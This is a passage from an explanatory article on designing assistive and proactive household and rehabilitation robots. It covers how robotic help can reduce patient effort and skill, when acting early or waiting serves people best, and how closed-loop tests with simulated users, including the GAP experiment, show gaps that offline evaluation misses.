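With the assistance, people made much smaller errors at the start and still learned to resist the push. But the robot never completely stopped helping, because it kept responding to normal variation in their steps. When the researchers had it largely ignore errors within each person's normal range, its help faded to zero, and people learned about as much as they had without help.

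Four of the participants also tried a version with $f_R$ set to 0.90, which is higher than the human average. The robot cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push, and the participants learned significantly less. Their steps looked good while the robot helped, so a designer who measured only step height would have missed the problem.

The participants were healthy people adapting to an artificial disturbance, so the experiment shows how a robot can take over a task but not how this affects recovery. Clinical trials provide more direct evidence, although they are small. *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery* (Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 trials in which the groups differed mainly in whether a robot helped, how much, or in what way. The table shows four of them and, for the stroke trials, gives the average improvement on a 66-point test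 of arm movement.

| Comparison | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assist-as-needed or constant guidance, after stroke | 38 | 4.0 points with assist-as-needed, 2.0 with constant guidance |
| Assist-as-needed or fixed help started by the patient, after spinal cord injury | 14 | No significant difference |
| High or low assistance, after stroke | 30 | 2.7 points with high assistance, 2.2 with low; not a significant difference |
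| Help in every session or half the sessions, after stroke | 13 | 9.1 points with help in every session, 5.8 with help in half |

The trial of assist-as-needed against constant guidance supports gradually reducing help, but the last trial suggests that withdrawing help for whole sessions can slow recovery. In the comparison of high and low assistance, patients succeeded at about 82% of movements with high assistance and 55% with low. Those who received more help also tended to be more motivated, although this difference wasn't significant either. Reinkensmeyer argues that succeeding with physical help can make patients more motivated and confident. A patient who fails nearly half the time may give up, which would reduce their effort more than slacking would.

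Choudhuri and colleagues combined nine trials with 272 people and found that, on average, results favoured the groups with more assistance or assistance better matched to the patient. The standardised difference was 0.43 (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.86), and they rated the certainty of this evidence as low. They excluded trials in which one group had to make more active effort than the other, so the analysis can't show how much harm slacking does.

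Other evidence suggests that slacking does slow recovery. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* (2026) cites an analysis of clinical data in which patients who slacked more improved less. This is only a correlation, and more severe injuries might cause patients both to slack more and to improve less. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early walking robot that didn't address slacking, and in the other, a robot moved patients' wrists while they stayed passive. Help therefore seems most likely to slow recovery when patients no longer have to try.

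Slacking is a gradual, automatic change in muscle force, whereas sitting down because a robot will make the tea is a decision. Both can hide how much the person is contributing. Someone who makes a perfect cup of tea with a robot's help may not be able to make one alone.

### Loss of skill and confidence

People need practice to gain or keep a skill, and a helper can take that practice away. In Kim and colleagues' study, people who steered the robot arm manually became much faster and needed fewer commands over the three weeks, while the autonomous group mainly became more consistent. The autonomous mode was so easy that people had little to learn, which is an advantage unless they later have to manage without it.

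The best-known experiment on losing ability through help used human helpers. In a randomized controlled trial published by Avorn and Langer in 1982, staff physically helped some nursing-home residents with a simple jigsaw puzzle and only encouraged others. When the residents later did a puzzle themselves, those who had been helped did worse than those who had only been encouraged.

Random assignment makes it likely that the type of support caused the difference, and there are at least two possible explanations for how it did. The residents who received help had less practice, and they may also have concluded that the staff thought they couldn't do the puzzle. A robot that moves the pieces would reduce practice in the same way, but it might damage people's confidence less, since they may not think a robot is judging them. The trial measured performance on a puzzle over a short period, so it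 can't show how quickly someone would lose the ability to dress or cook.

Margret Baltes and colleagues studied how this kind of dependence can develop in everyday care. In *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents* (Baltes, Burgess and Stewart, 1980), four observers watched six staff members and the 48 residents they cared for during an hour of morning care on each of 11 days. *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care* (Barton, Baltes and Orzech, 1980) reported similar observations of 36 residents and 17 staff.

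These studies found that staff tended to respond to dependence with help and attention, but often ignored residents who washed or dressed themselves. A resident who wants company therefore has a reason to let someone else do up their buttons. Staff reward dependence this way even though they may just be trying to be kind or to finish on time.

A follow-up study, *On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, observed 40 residents for 14 days on three occasions, three months apart. Their behaviour was very stable, and the pattern of interactions was similar whatever their health. This makes it less likely that staff were simply giving attention to the residents who needed the most physical help. Observation alone can't prove that attention caused the dependence, but Barton and colleagues note earlier findings that changing how others respond can make residents more or less independent.

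A robot's attention is probably less rewarding than a person's, so this mechanism may be weaker with robots. But a robot can create a similar incentive if it talks to someone only when they need help. A designer could avoid this by having the robot also respond when the person does something alone. If a robot takes over morning care completely, the resident may also lose one of their few regular conversations with another person.

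The studies by Harari and Amir, described earlier, suggest that unprompted help can also make people doubt their own competence. People who felt more threatened by the help they imagined were less willing to accept help or use the software in future. In the first experiment, people rated their likely future use of ChatGPT at 57 on average when help came unprompted, compared with 66 when they asked for it.

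Feeling threatened may explain only part of this fall. In Harari and Amir's analysis, each extra point on the threat scale went with a drop of about 6.5 points in likely future use. Unprompted help from ChatGPT raised the threat score by 0.33, which would account for about two of the nine points. In the second experiment, the same calculation accounts for more than half of the drop when the software offered help, and all of it when the software acted without asking. The experiments measured what people said they would do, so they don't show whether people became less able to do their work.

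None of these studies followed people living with an assistive robot to see whether they lost skills. The risk is plausible because less practice should have a similar effect whether a person or a robot provides the help, but nobody yet knows how large the risk is or how soon any loss would appear.

### When waiting takes control away

For some people, a robot that waits does more harm than one that acts early. *How older adults with physical impairments maintain their autonomy in nursing homes*, a study in which researchers shadowed 17 residents for a day each, distinguishes making a decision from carrying it out. The residents could generally decide how they wanted to live but depended on other people to carry out many of those decisions. If someone has decided to have tea and can't reach the kettle, leaving them to make it alone doesn't give them more control.

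In the robot-arm study, for example, most participants couldn't pick up any of the six test objects before the robot helped them, so even the manual mode gave them a new ability. They enjoyed being in charge, but that doesn't mean they would have been better off with less help.

Doing every step can also take so long that the person has no time for anything else. One of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants owned a robot arm without autonomous features and estimated that picking up one piece of fruit and bringing it to his mouth took about 45 minutes. The feeding robot's trials averaged 1.5 minutes. At those speeds, 20 bites would take 15 hours with the manual arm and half an hour with the feeding robot. Another participant disliked even choosing the angles, saying, "I didn't like having it do step by step."

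People who tire quickly face a similar problem over a day. Suppose someone can manage ten demanding actions before they need to rest, and making breakfast takes eight. A robot that waits until they are visibly struggling may save them one or two actions at breakfast, but by then they have little energy left for getting dressed or going out. They might prefer to have breakfast made for them and save their energy for walking to the shop.

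Asking a robot for help can also be hard. Some of the people who tried the feeding robot controlled it by sipping and puffing on a tube or pressing a button with their head. When they ate with a companion, they generally rated a screen higher than voice commands, and one said that talking to the robot interrupted the conversation. Having to speak a request before every bite would make it harder for them to enjoy a meal with someone else.

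The robot can make asking easier without guessing what these people want. In one version, it brought the food when the person opened their mouth, a cue that human caregivers also use. This help is reactive, but requesting it takes almost no effort. The researchers also made the robot wait five seconds after the person opened their mouth, as a deliberate error, and nobody noticed the delay. A short wait may therefore do little harm if the person can start the next step easily.

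Reactive help doesn't work when the person isn't aware of the need. Someone who hasn't noticed a pan burning won't ask for help or show any difficulty until there is smoke. The care robot that prompts Brian Marquis to wash is proactive in starting the conversation, but he still does the washing, which avoids much of the lost practice seen in the nursing-home studies.

### Choosing what to leave to the person

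A designer therefore has to decide which parts of a task the robot should do and when it should act. These decisions depend on why the person needs help.

| The person's situation | What to leave to them | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| They are recovering a movement | The effort of moving | Help when the movement falls short, then reduce the help |
| They can't make the movement and won't regain it | What happens, when and how fast | Carry out the whole movement after one easy command |
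| They can do the task but tire quickly | The steps they most want to do | Take over the most tiring steps |
| They can do the task but forget to | The task itself | Remind them at a suitable time |
| They may not notice danger | Everything that is safe for them to do | Warn them early, and act if it has permission and the warning fails |

Many people fit more than one row, and the same person may need different help in the evening than in the morning. During setup, a robot can ask which steps the person wants to keep doing themselves, and it can make that answer easy to change later. One person may want to pour the tea because it makes them feel at home, while another may care only about choosing the drink. Leaving the choice of drink to the person also avoids evidence loss.

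Gradually reducing help makes sense when someone wants to regain or keep a skill. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) built a stroke trial on this principle in *Robot-assisted therapy in stratified intervention*, reasoning that patients benefit from assistance early in recovery but need more challenge later. In the kitchen, the robot could begin by bringing the tea, then point to the cupboard, then give only a reminder, and finally do nothing. It would move forward a stage when the person succeeds and back a stage when they get stuck.

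How quickly the robot reduces its help matters, as it did on the treadmill. If the robot waits for a month of perfect mornings before helping less, the person may have stopped trying by then. If it switches overnight from bringing the tea to doing nothing, the person may fail and lose confidence. The robot should also ignore small variations, such as the person taking an extra minute to find a mug, or it may never stop helping.

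Fading is wrong for someone whose condition is getting worse, because the robot would keep withdrawing help just as they needed more. It is also wrong if the person doesn't care about the skill. A physiotherapist may think making breakfast is good exercise, but the person may have better uses for their energy.

A designer has to see what someone can do without the robot to find out whether they are keeping a skill. If the person agrees, the robot could stand back one morning a month while they make tea, and record how long it takes and where they get stuck. It should be ready to step in if they are about to spill boiling water. The person should also rate their confidence beforehand, because someone who can still make tea but thinks they can't may never try.

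## Testing the timing with people who react to the robot

The easiest way to test a proactive robot is to replay a recording of someone's day and check the robot's predictions against what the person did next. Patel and colleagues tested SLaTe-PRO this way in 2023, scoring each ten-minute step separately. If the system wrongly predicted at 8:00 that the person would want cereal, that counted as one error, and the recording continued unchanged at 8:10. In a real kitchen, the robot would have put a box of cereal on the table by 8:10, and the person would have to work around it.

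This method, called *offline evaluation*, leaves out three effects of the robot's actions. The robot changes the room, the person responds by doing something they wouldn't otherwise have done, and the robot later learns from records that include its own mistakes. *Closed-loop evaluation* captures these effects by testing the robot with a real or simulated person who reacts to it.

### Comparing the day with and without the robot

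Patel and Chernova measure a robot's effectiveness as the change in value minus the change in cost:

$$\Delta V - \Delta C = \big[V(\xi) - V(\xi')\big] - \big[C(\xi) - C(\xi')\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is everything that happens with the robot present, and $\xi'$ is what would have happened without it. $V$ is the total value of the goals the person completes, and $C$ is the total cost of the person's and the robot's actions. If the robot fetches tea for someone who would have made it anyway, $C$ falls. If they would otherwise have gone without tea, or if they use the time they save to water the plants, $V$ rises. Wrong help raises $C$ because it gives the person extra work.

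Without this comparison, a high success rate can be hard to interpret. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) followed one person with Down syndrome who used a voice assistant at home for nine months. The assistant gave 1,350 unprompted reminders that called for action, and the person completed the task after 1,280 of them, or 95%. The reminders led to 80 more completed tasks if the person would have done 1,200 of them anyway, but 980 more if the person would have done only 300.

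### Two ways a recording can mislead

Patel and Chernova prove two results about the gap between offline and closed-loop testing. The first is about mistakes that lead to more mistakes. Suppose the robot errs at each step with probability $\varepsilon_0$, and every error raises that probability by $k$, because it leaves the room looking less like the rooms in the training data. After $S = (1-\varepsilon_0)/k$ errors, the robot errs at every step. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it reaches that point by step

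$$t = \left(\frac{\sqrt{L/2} + \sqrt{L/2 + 4\varepsilon_0 S}}{2\varepsilon_0}\right)^2, \qquad L = \ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

If the robot starts with a 10% error rate and each error adds one percentage point, the rate reaches 100% after 90 errors. The formula gives a 95% chance that this happens within about 1,350 steps. This limit is cautious because the proof counts errors as if the rate stayed at 10%. When the rate rises with each error, the average is only about 235 steps. A replay would still show a 10% error rate, because it returns the room to its recorded state after every step.

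The model assumes that nothing ever brings the error rate back down. In a real home, people put things away and engineers retrain the robot, so total failure isn't inevitable. The model still helps explain how a small error rate in a replay can become a large one in use.

The second result is about people who change their plans. Patel and Chernova give the example of a busy person who always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. Once the robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person has time to make a vegetable omelette instead. A robot that has prepared only for the recorded breakfast won't bring the vegetables. If $N(\pi, g)$ is the net value of robot policy $\pi$ when the person has goals $g$, and $H(\pi)$ is the goals they adopt in response to that policy, then

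$$\max_{\pi} N(\pi, H(\pi)) \;\ge\; N(\pi_{\text{off}}, H(\pi_{\text{off}}))$$

where $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the best policy for the recorded goals. The inequality itself is almost trivial, since the best policy is at least as good as any other. The useful part is the condition for a real gap, which is that the person moves to more valuable goals that $\pi_{\text{off}}$ doesn't serve as well as it could.

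The two results can bias a replay in opposite directions. Accumulating errors make a replay too favourable to the robot, but a replay that counts only scrambled eggs leaves out the benefit to someone who switches to an omelette because they prefer it.

### What happened when simulated people could react

In a 2026 experiment, Patel and Chernova measured the effect of the first gap. They ran robots in three simulated households and created two kinds of simulated user. They used recorded routines to represent what would have happened without help.

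The scripted user follows the recorded routine. They skip any step the robot has already done, and if an object isn't where they expect it, they fetch it at the usual time from where the robot left it. The second user is a language model, gpt-4o-mini, which is given the day's events so far and the plans for the next two hours. When the robot does something that doesn't match those plans, the model chooses whether to accept the change, undo it, or redirect the object to where the person will need it. Its instructions include the example of a robot putting raw steak in a kitchen cabinet, which the person should undo because the meat will spoil.

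The researchers report two main measures, both as percentages of the actions the person would have taken alone. *Net actions saved* is the number of actions the person could skip, minus the extra actions they took to undo the robot's work. *Perturbed actions* are actions the person still had to do, but from the wrong starting place.

They compared their own system, GAP, with SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, the two routine predictors described earlier. They also tested a language model that only predicted the person's next moves, using up to 14 days of records, and an "oracle" that knew the person's future moves and acted one ten-minute step ahead.

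| System | F1 offline | F1, language-model user | Net saved, language-model user | Perturbed, language-model user | Net saved, scripted user | Perturbed, scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| Language model alone | – | 0.076 | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| GAP | – | 0.388 | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
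| Oracle | – | 0.617 | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

Of the two older systems, STREAK had the better offline score but did far worse with the language-model user. For every 100 actions that user would have taken alone, STREAK added about 160. It would have added more if the researchers hadn't limited it to two actions per step to keep its behaviour under control. One likely reason is that STREAK predicts the next arrangement of objects from the current one. If the person puts a bowl back in the cupboard, the room looks as it did before, so STREAK may move the bowl again. The scripted user leaves the bowl where it is until they need it, so the same mistakes appear as perturbed actions with that user.

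The shares of actions saved and perturbed have to be considered together, along with how much extra effort a perturbed action takes. With the scripted user, STREAK saved 20.3% of actions and perturbed 48.3%, so the perturbations outweigh the savings if looking for a misplaced object takes more than about 0.42 times the effort of an ordinary action. GAP's help to the language-model user would remain worthwhile until each perturbation took about as much effort as 1.5 ordinary actions.

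The oracle's results show how much help was possible. The oracle saved less than half of the language-model user's actions because people often move several objects within ten minutes, and it couldn't get to all of them first. GAP achieved about 40% of the oracle's saving with that user and 60% with the scripted one. Even the oracle perturbed about 8% of actions, so a designer shouldn't expect that share to reach zero.

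### How GAP adjusts to the person

GAP's general design, described earlier, combines goal inference with routine prediction. Its better results in the closed loop probably depend on how it treats its own actions and the person's responses:

1. GAP keeps 1,000 weighted guesses about what the person is doing. When the person acts, it uses the usual steps for each goal to check whether the action continues a goal, starts a new one or fits neither.
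2. When the robot completes a step, GAP marks that step as done in some of the guesses, but doesn't treat it as evidence of what the person wants. If the person exactly reverses the step, the guesses that had marked it as done lose weight.
3. GAP lists possible actions for current and upcoming goals, and drops those below a confidence threshold.
4. It scores the rest by whether the necessary earlier steps are complete, whether the time is right, and how often the person has accepted that object in that place.

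GAP learns the right timing separately for each action. At first, it may put something out up to 30 minutes before it expects the person to need it. This lead time grows by about 1.7 minutes after a success and shrinks by about 3.3 minutes after the person reverses or replaces the robot's action. The two adjustments balance when one action in three fails. A designer who wants fewer failures could make the lead time shrink more after each one.

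The acceptance rate starts high and changes with experience, with recent days counting for more. GAP also avoids repeating an action that day if the person has just rejected it. Both rules depend on people objecting to help they don't want. If a coffee drinker accepts the tea without objecting, GAP could learn to bring tea earlier.

This experiment used a confidence threshold of only 0.1, which saved the most actions and gave the highest F1 score. The formula for the action threshold would give 0.1 if correct help were worth nine times the harm of wrong help. But more than half of GAP's actions were correct even with the language-model user, so a score of 0.1 doesn't mean a 10% chance of being right. Designers can't copy this number to another robot without calibrating that robot's scores.

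### Retraining on data the robot has altered

Every five days, the researchers retrained each system on all the data so far, including the robot's own actions. To measure the effect of including those actions, they also ran a version in which the robot only watched until the last five days, so its training data contained none of its own actions. These tests used the scripted user.

SLaTe-PRO saved 24.2% of actions when trained on the unaltered data and 16.6% when trained on data altered to include its own actions. With the altered data, GAP's savings fell from 36.1% to 30.8%, but its perturbed actions fell from 16.0% to 10.1%. GAP therefore did better with the altered data if avoiding a perturbed action is worth more than saving about 0.9 of an ordinary action. STREAK, which Bartoli and colleagues designed to keep learning as conditions change, saved almost no actions with the unaltered data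 and 20.3% with the altered data.

It is better to keep the robot's rejected actions in the records, and label who moved each object, than to keep only the person's actions and the help they accepted. When Patel and Chernova removed the robot's mistakes, net savings fell by 14.3 percentage points and perturbed actions rose by 19.1 points. They suggest that the cleaned records were less like the situations the robot would face, because it would go on making mistakes. For example, a robot that never trains on a morning with a bowl in the wrong place has no examples of what the person does next. The labels can also keep the robot from treating its own tidying as evidence of what the person likes, the error described earlier.

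### What simulated people leave out

The experiment shows that offline scores can be badly wrong, but its percentages may not apply to real homes. Both simulated users kept the goals in the recorded routines, although the language model could sometimes act on a later goal early. Neither used the time saved to take on a new goal, such as making an omelette, so $\Delta V$ was close to zero and the second gap remained untested. Patel and Chernova also gave every ordinary action the same cost, so carrying a full pot counted the same as moving a spoon. The simulated users didn't get tired or annoyed, or lose the ability to do things themselves. Because gpt-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, the poor result for the language model alone is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

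The choice of simulated user can also change the results. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tested four AI assistants on 50 scenarios, with three different models playing the user. Acceptance rates were between 23% and 49% with Claude as the user, and between 74% and 80% with Qwen. The assistants' ranking stayed the same with all three user models, which suggests that simulation is better for comparing systems than for estimating how often real people will object. But the ranking did change in Patel and Chernova's experiment, where STREAK saved more actions than SLaTe-PRO with the scripted user and far fewer with the language-model user.

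Some newer simulations include a user whose attitude changes. The test environment in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) has ten scenarios for AI agents, each lasting seven to ten simulated days. The simulated user's trust depends on earlier interactions, so repeated interruptions can make them less willing to accept help later. Some scenarios include opportunities that the agent should ignore because they are no longer relevant or someone has already dealt with them. A similar test for household robots would account for some of the annoyance that Patel and Chernova leave out, but its designers would still have to decide how quickly trust falls.

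### Long trials in real homes

Trials with real people avoid these assumptions, but few test robots that do physical jobs. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that researchers have deployed relatively few object-handling robots for repeated use at home. The longest recent trials mainly involve reminders and conversation.

*UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) describes pilot studies with five families, each lasting about six months. The University of New Hampshire project is the one that supplied the Marquis family's robot. One participant initially wanted a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes for walks, but later felt it was undermining his independence. A survey in the first week would have recorded the reminder as welcome help. UNH (2026) reports that participants and carers gave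 positive feedback after the home tests. The team planned a larger randomised trial, which could show how much of the benefit comes from the robot.

In *Systematic Co-Design of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Innovations for Healthy Aging*, three people with dementia and their carers set goals and rated their progress over three months with a robot. One pair's scores rose after the researchers changed some reminders from fixed times to triggers based on what was happening at home. This supports timing reminders to the situation, but the researchers also improved the robot's navigation and made some goals easier, such as by reducing one activity from three or four days a week to one. The scores would probably have risen without the change in timing.

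People can also enjoy a robot for a long time without a measurable benefit. In *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot*, five women aged 85 to 90 lived with a small talking robot for a year and a half. Four wanted to keep using it, although standard psychological scales showed no consistent improvement.

None of these trials compared earlier with later help for the same person. Shorter studies can test whether a method of timing works at all. For example, the robot in *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) took a picture of the room before each reminder to check that the moment was suitable. Each family had the robot for about four days, too short to find out whether they would still want the reminders a month later.

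### A twelve-week test

A designer can combine Patel and Chernova's comparison with a longer home trial. One possible plan, with the person's agreement, is as follows:

1. For the first two weeks, the robot watches but helps only if there is danger. This provides a baseline of what the person does, how long it takes and which goals they leave unfinished.
2. For the next eight weeks, the robot alternates between two weeks of on-request help and two weeks of proactive help, with a coin toss to decide which comes first. It can do the same jobs in both, so a difference is more likely to come from the timing than from the amount of help.
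3. During the proactive weeks, the robot withholds help at random, as described earlier. It also acts on a few harmless occasions when its confidence is slightly below the threshold, to test a lower one.
4. For the last two weeks, the robot stops helping again, except in danger. The designer compares the person's speed, success and confidence with the first two weeks.

The robot should log every action that the person undoes or redirects, along with its confidence at the time. It should also log its questions and the person's answers. A daily video review like the one Lee and colleagues used can reveal missed needs. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) also recommends recording technical faults, such as failed docking and lost network connections, and how long the robot takes to recover. Without these records, a designer might raise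 the threshold because of a late delivery caused by a Wi-Fi failure.

| What the designer measures | Reason to raise the threshold | Reason to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Undone and redirected actions | Help just above the threshold is worth less than waiting | Help just below the threshold is worth more than waiting |
| Missed needs | – | The robot often had the right guess but held back, and the person struggled or gave up |
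| Answers to questions | They often contradict the robot's confident guesses | They nearly always confirm its guess |
| The final weeks without help | The person has lost a skill they wanted to keep | They can do as much as before, but leave important goals unfinished |
| Change over the weeks | Complaints increase, or people accept things they don't choose when help is withheld | Corrections fall, and people's unaided choices still match the robot's help |

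The first row concerns help near the threshold because the average over all the robot's help can be misleading. A robot that does very well when it is 95% sure may have a good average even if everything it does when it is 75% sure is a nuisance. Raising the threshold would remove only the help it gives when it is least sure.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.75. On 40 occasions when its confidence was between 0.75 and 0.80, the robot helped immediately. It saved the person an action 26 times, the person undid its work 8 times, and they redirected an object 6 times. If undoing counts as one action and redirecting as half of one, the net saving is 26 − 8 − 3 = 15 actions, which is better than having no robot. On 40 similar occasions, the robot randomly held back for a step before helping. It saved 22 actions and the person undid its work twice, for a net saving of 20. This suggests raising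 the threshold, but a difference of five actions in 40 occasions could easily be chance, so the designer would need data from more weeks or more homes before making the change.

Some corrections call for a shorter lead time rather than a different threshold. If people keep putting back an object the robot brought and then fetching it half an hour later, the robot has guessed correctly but acted too early. Raising the threshold to prevent this would also remove help that came at a good moment.
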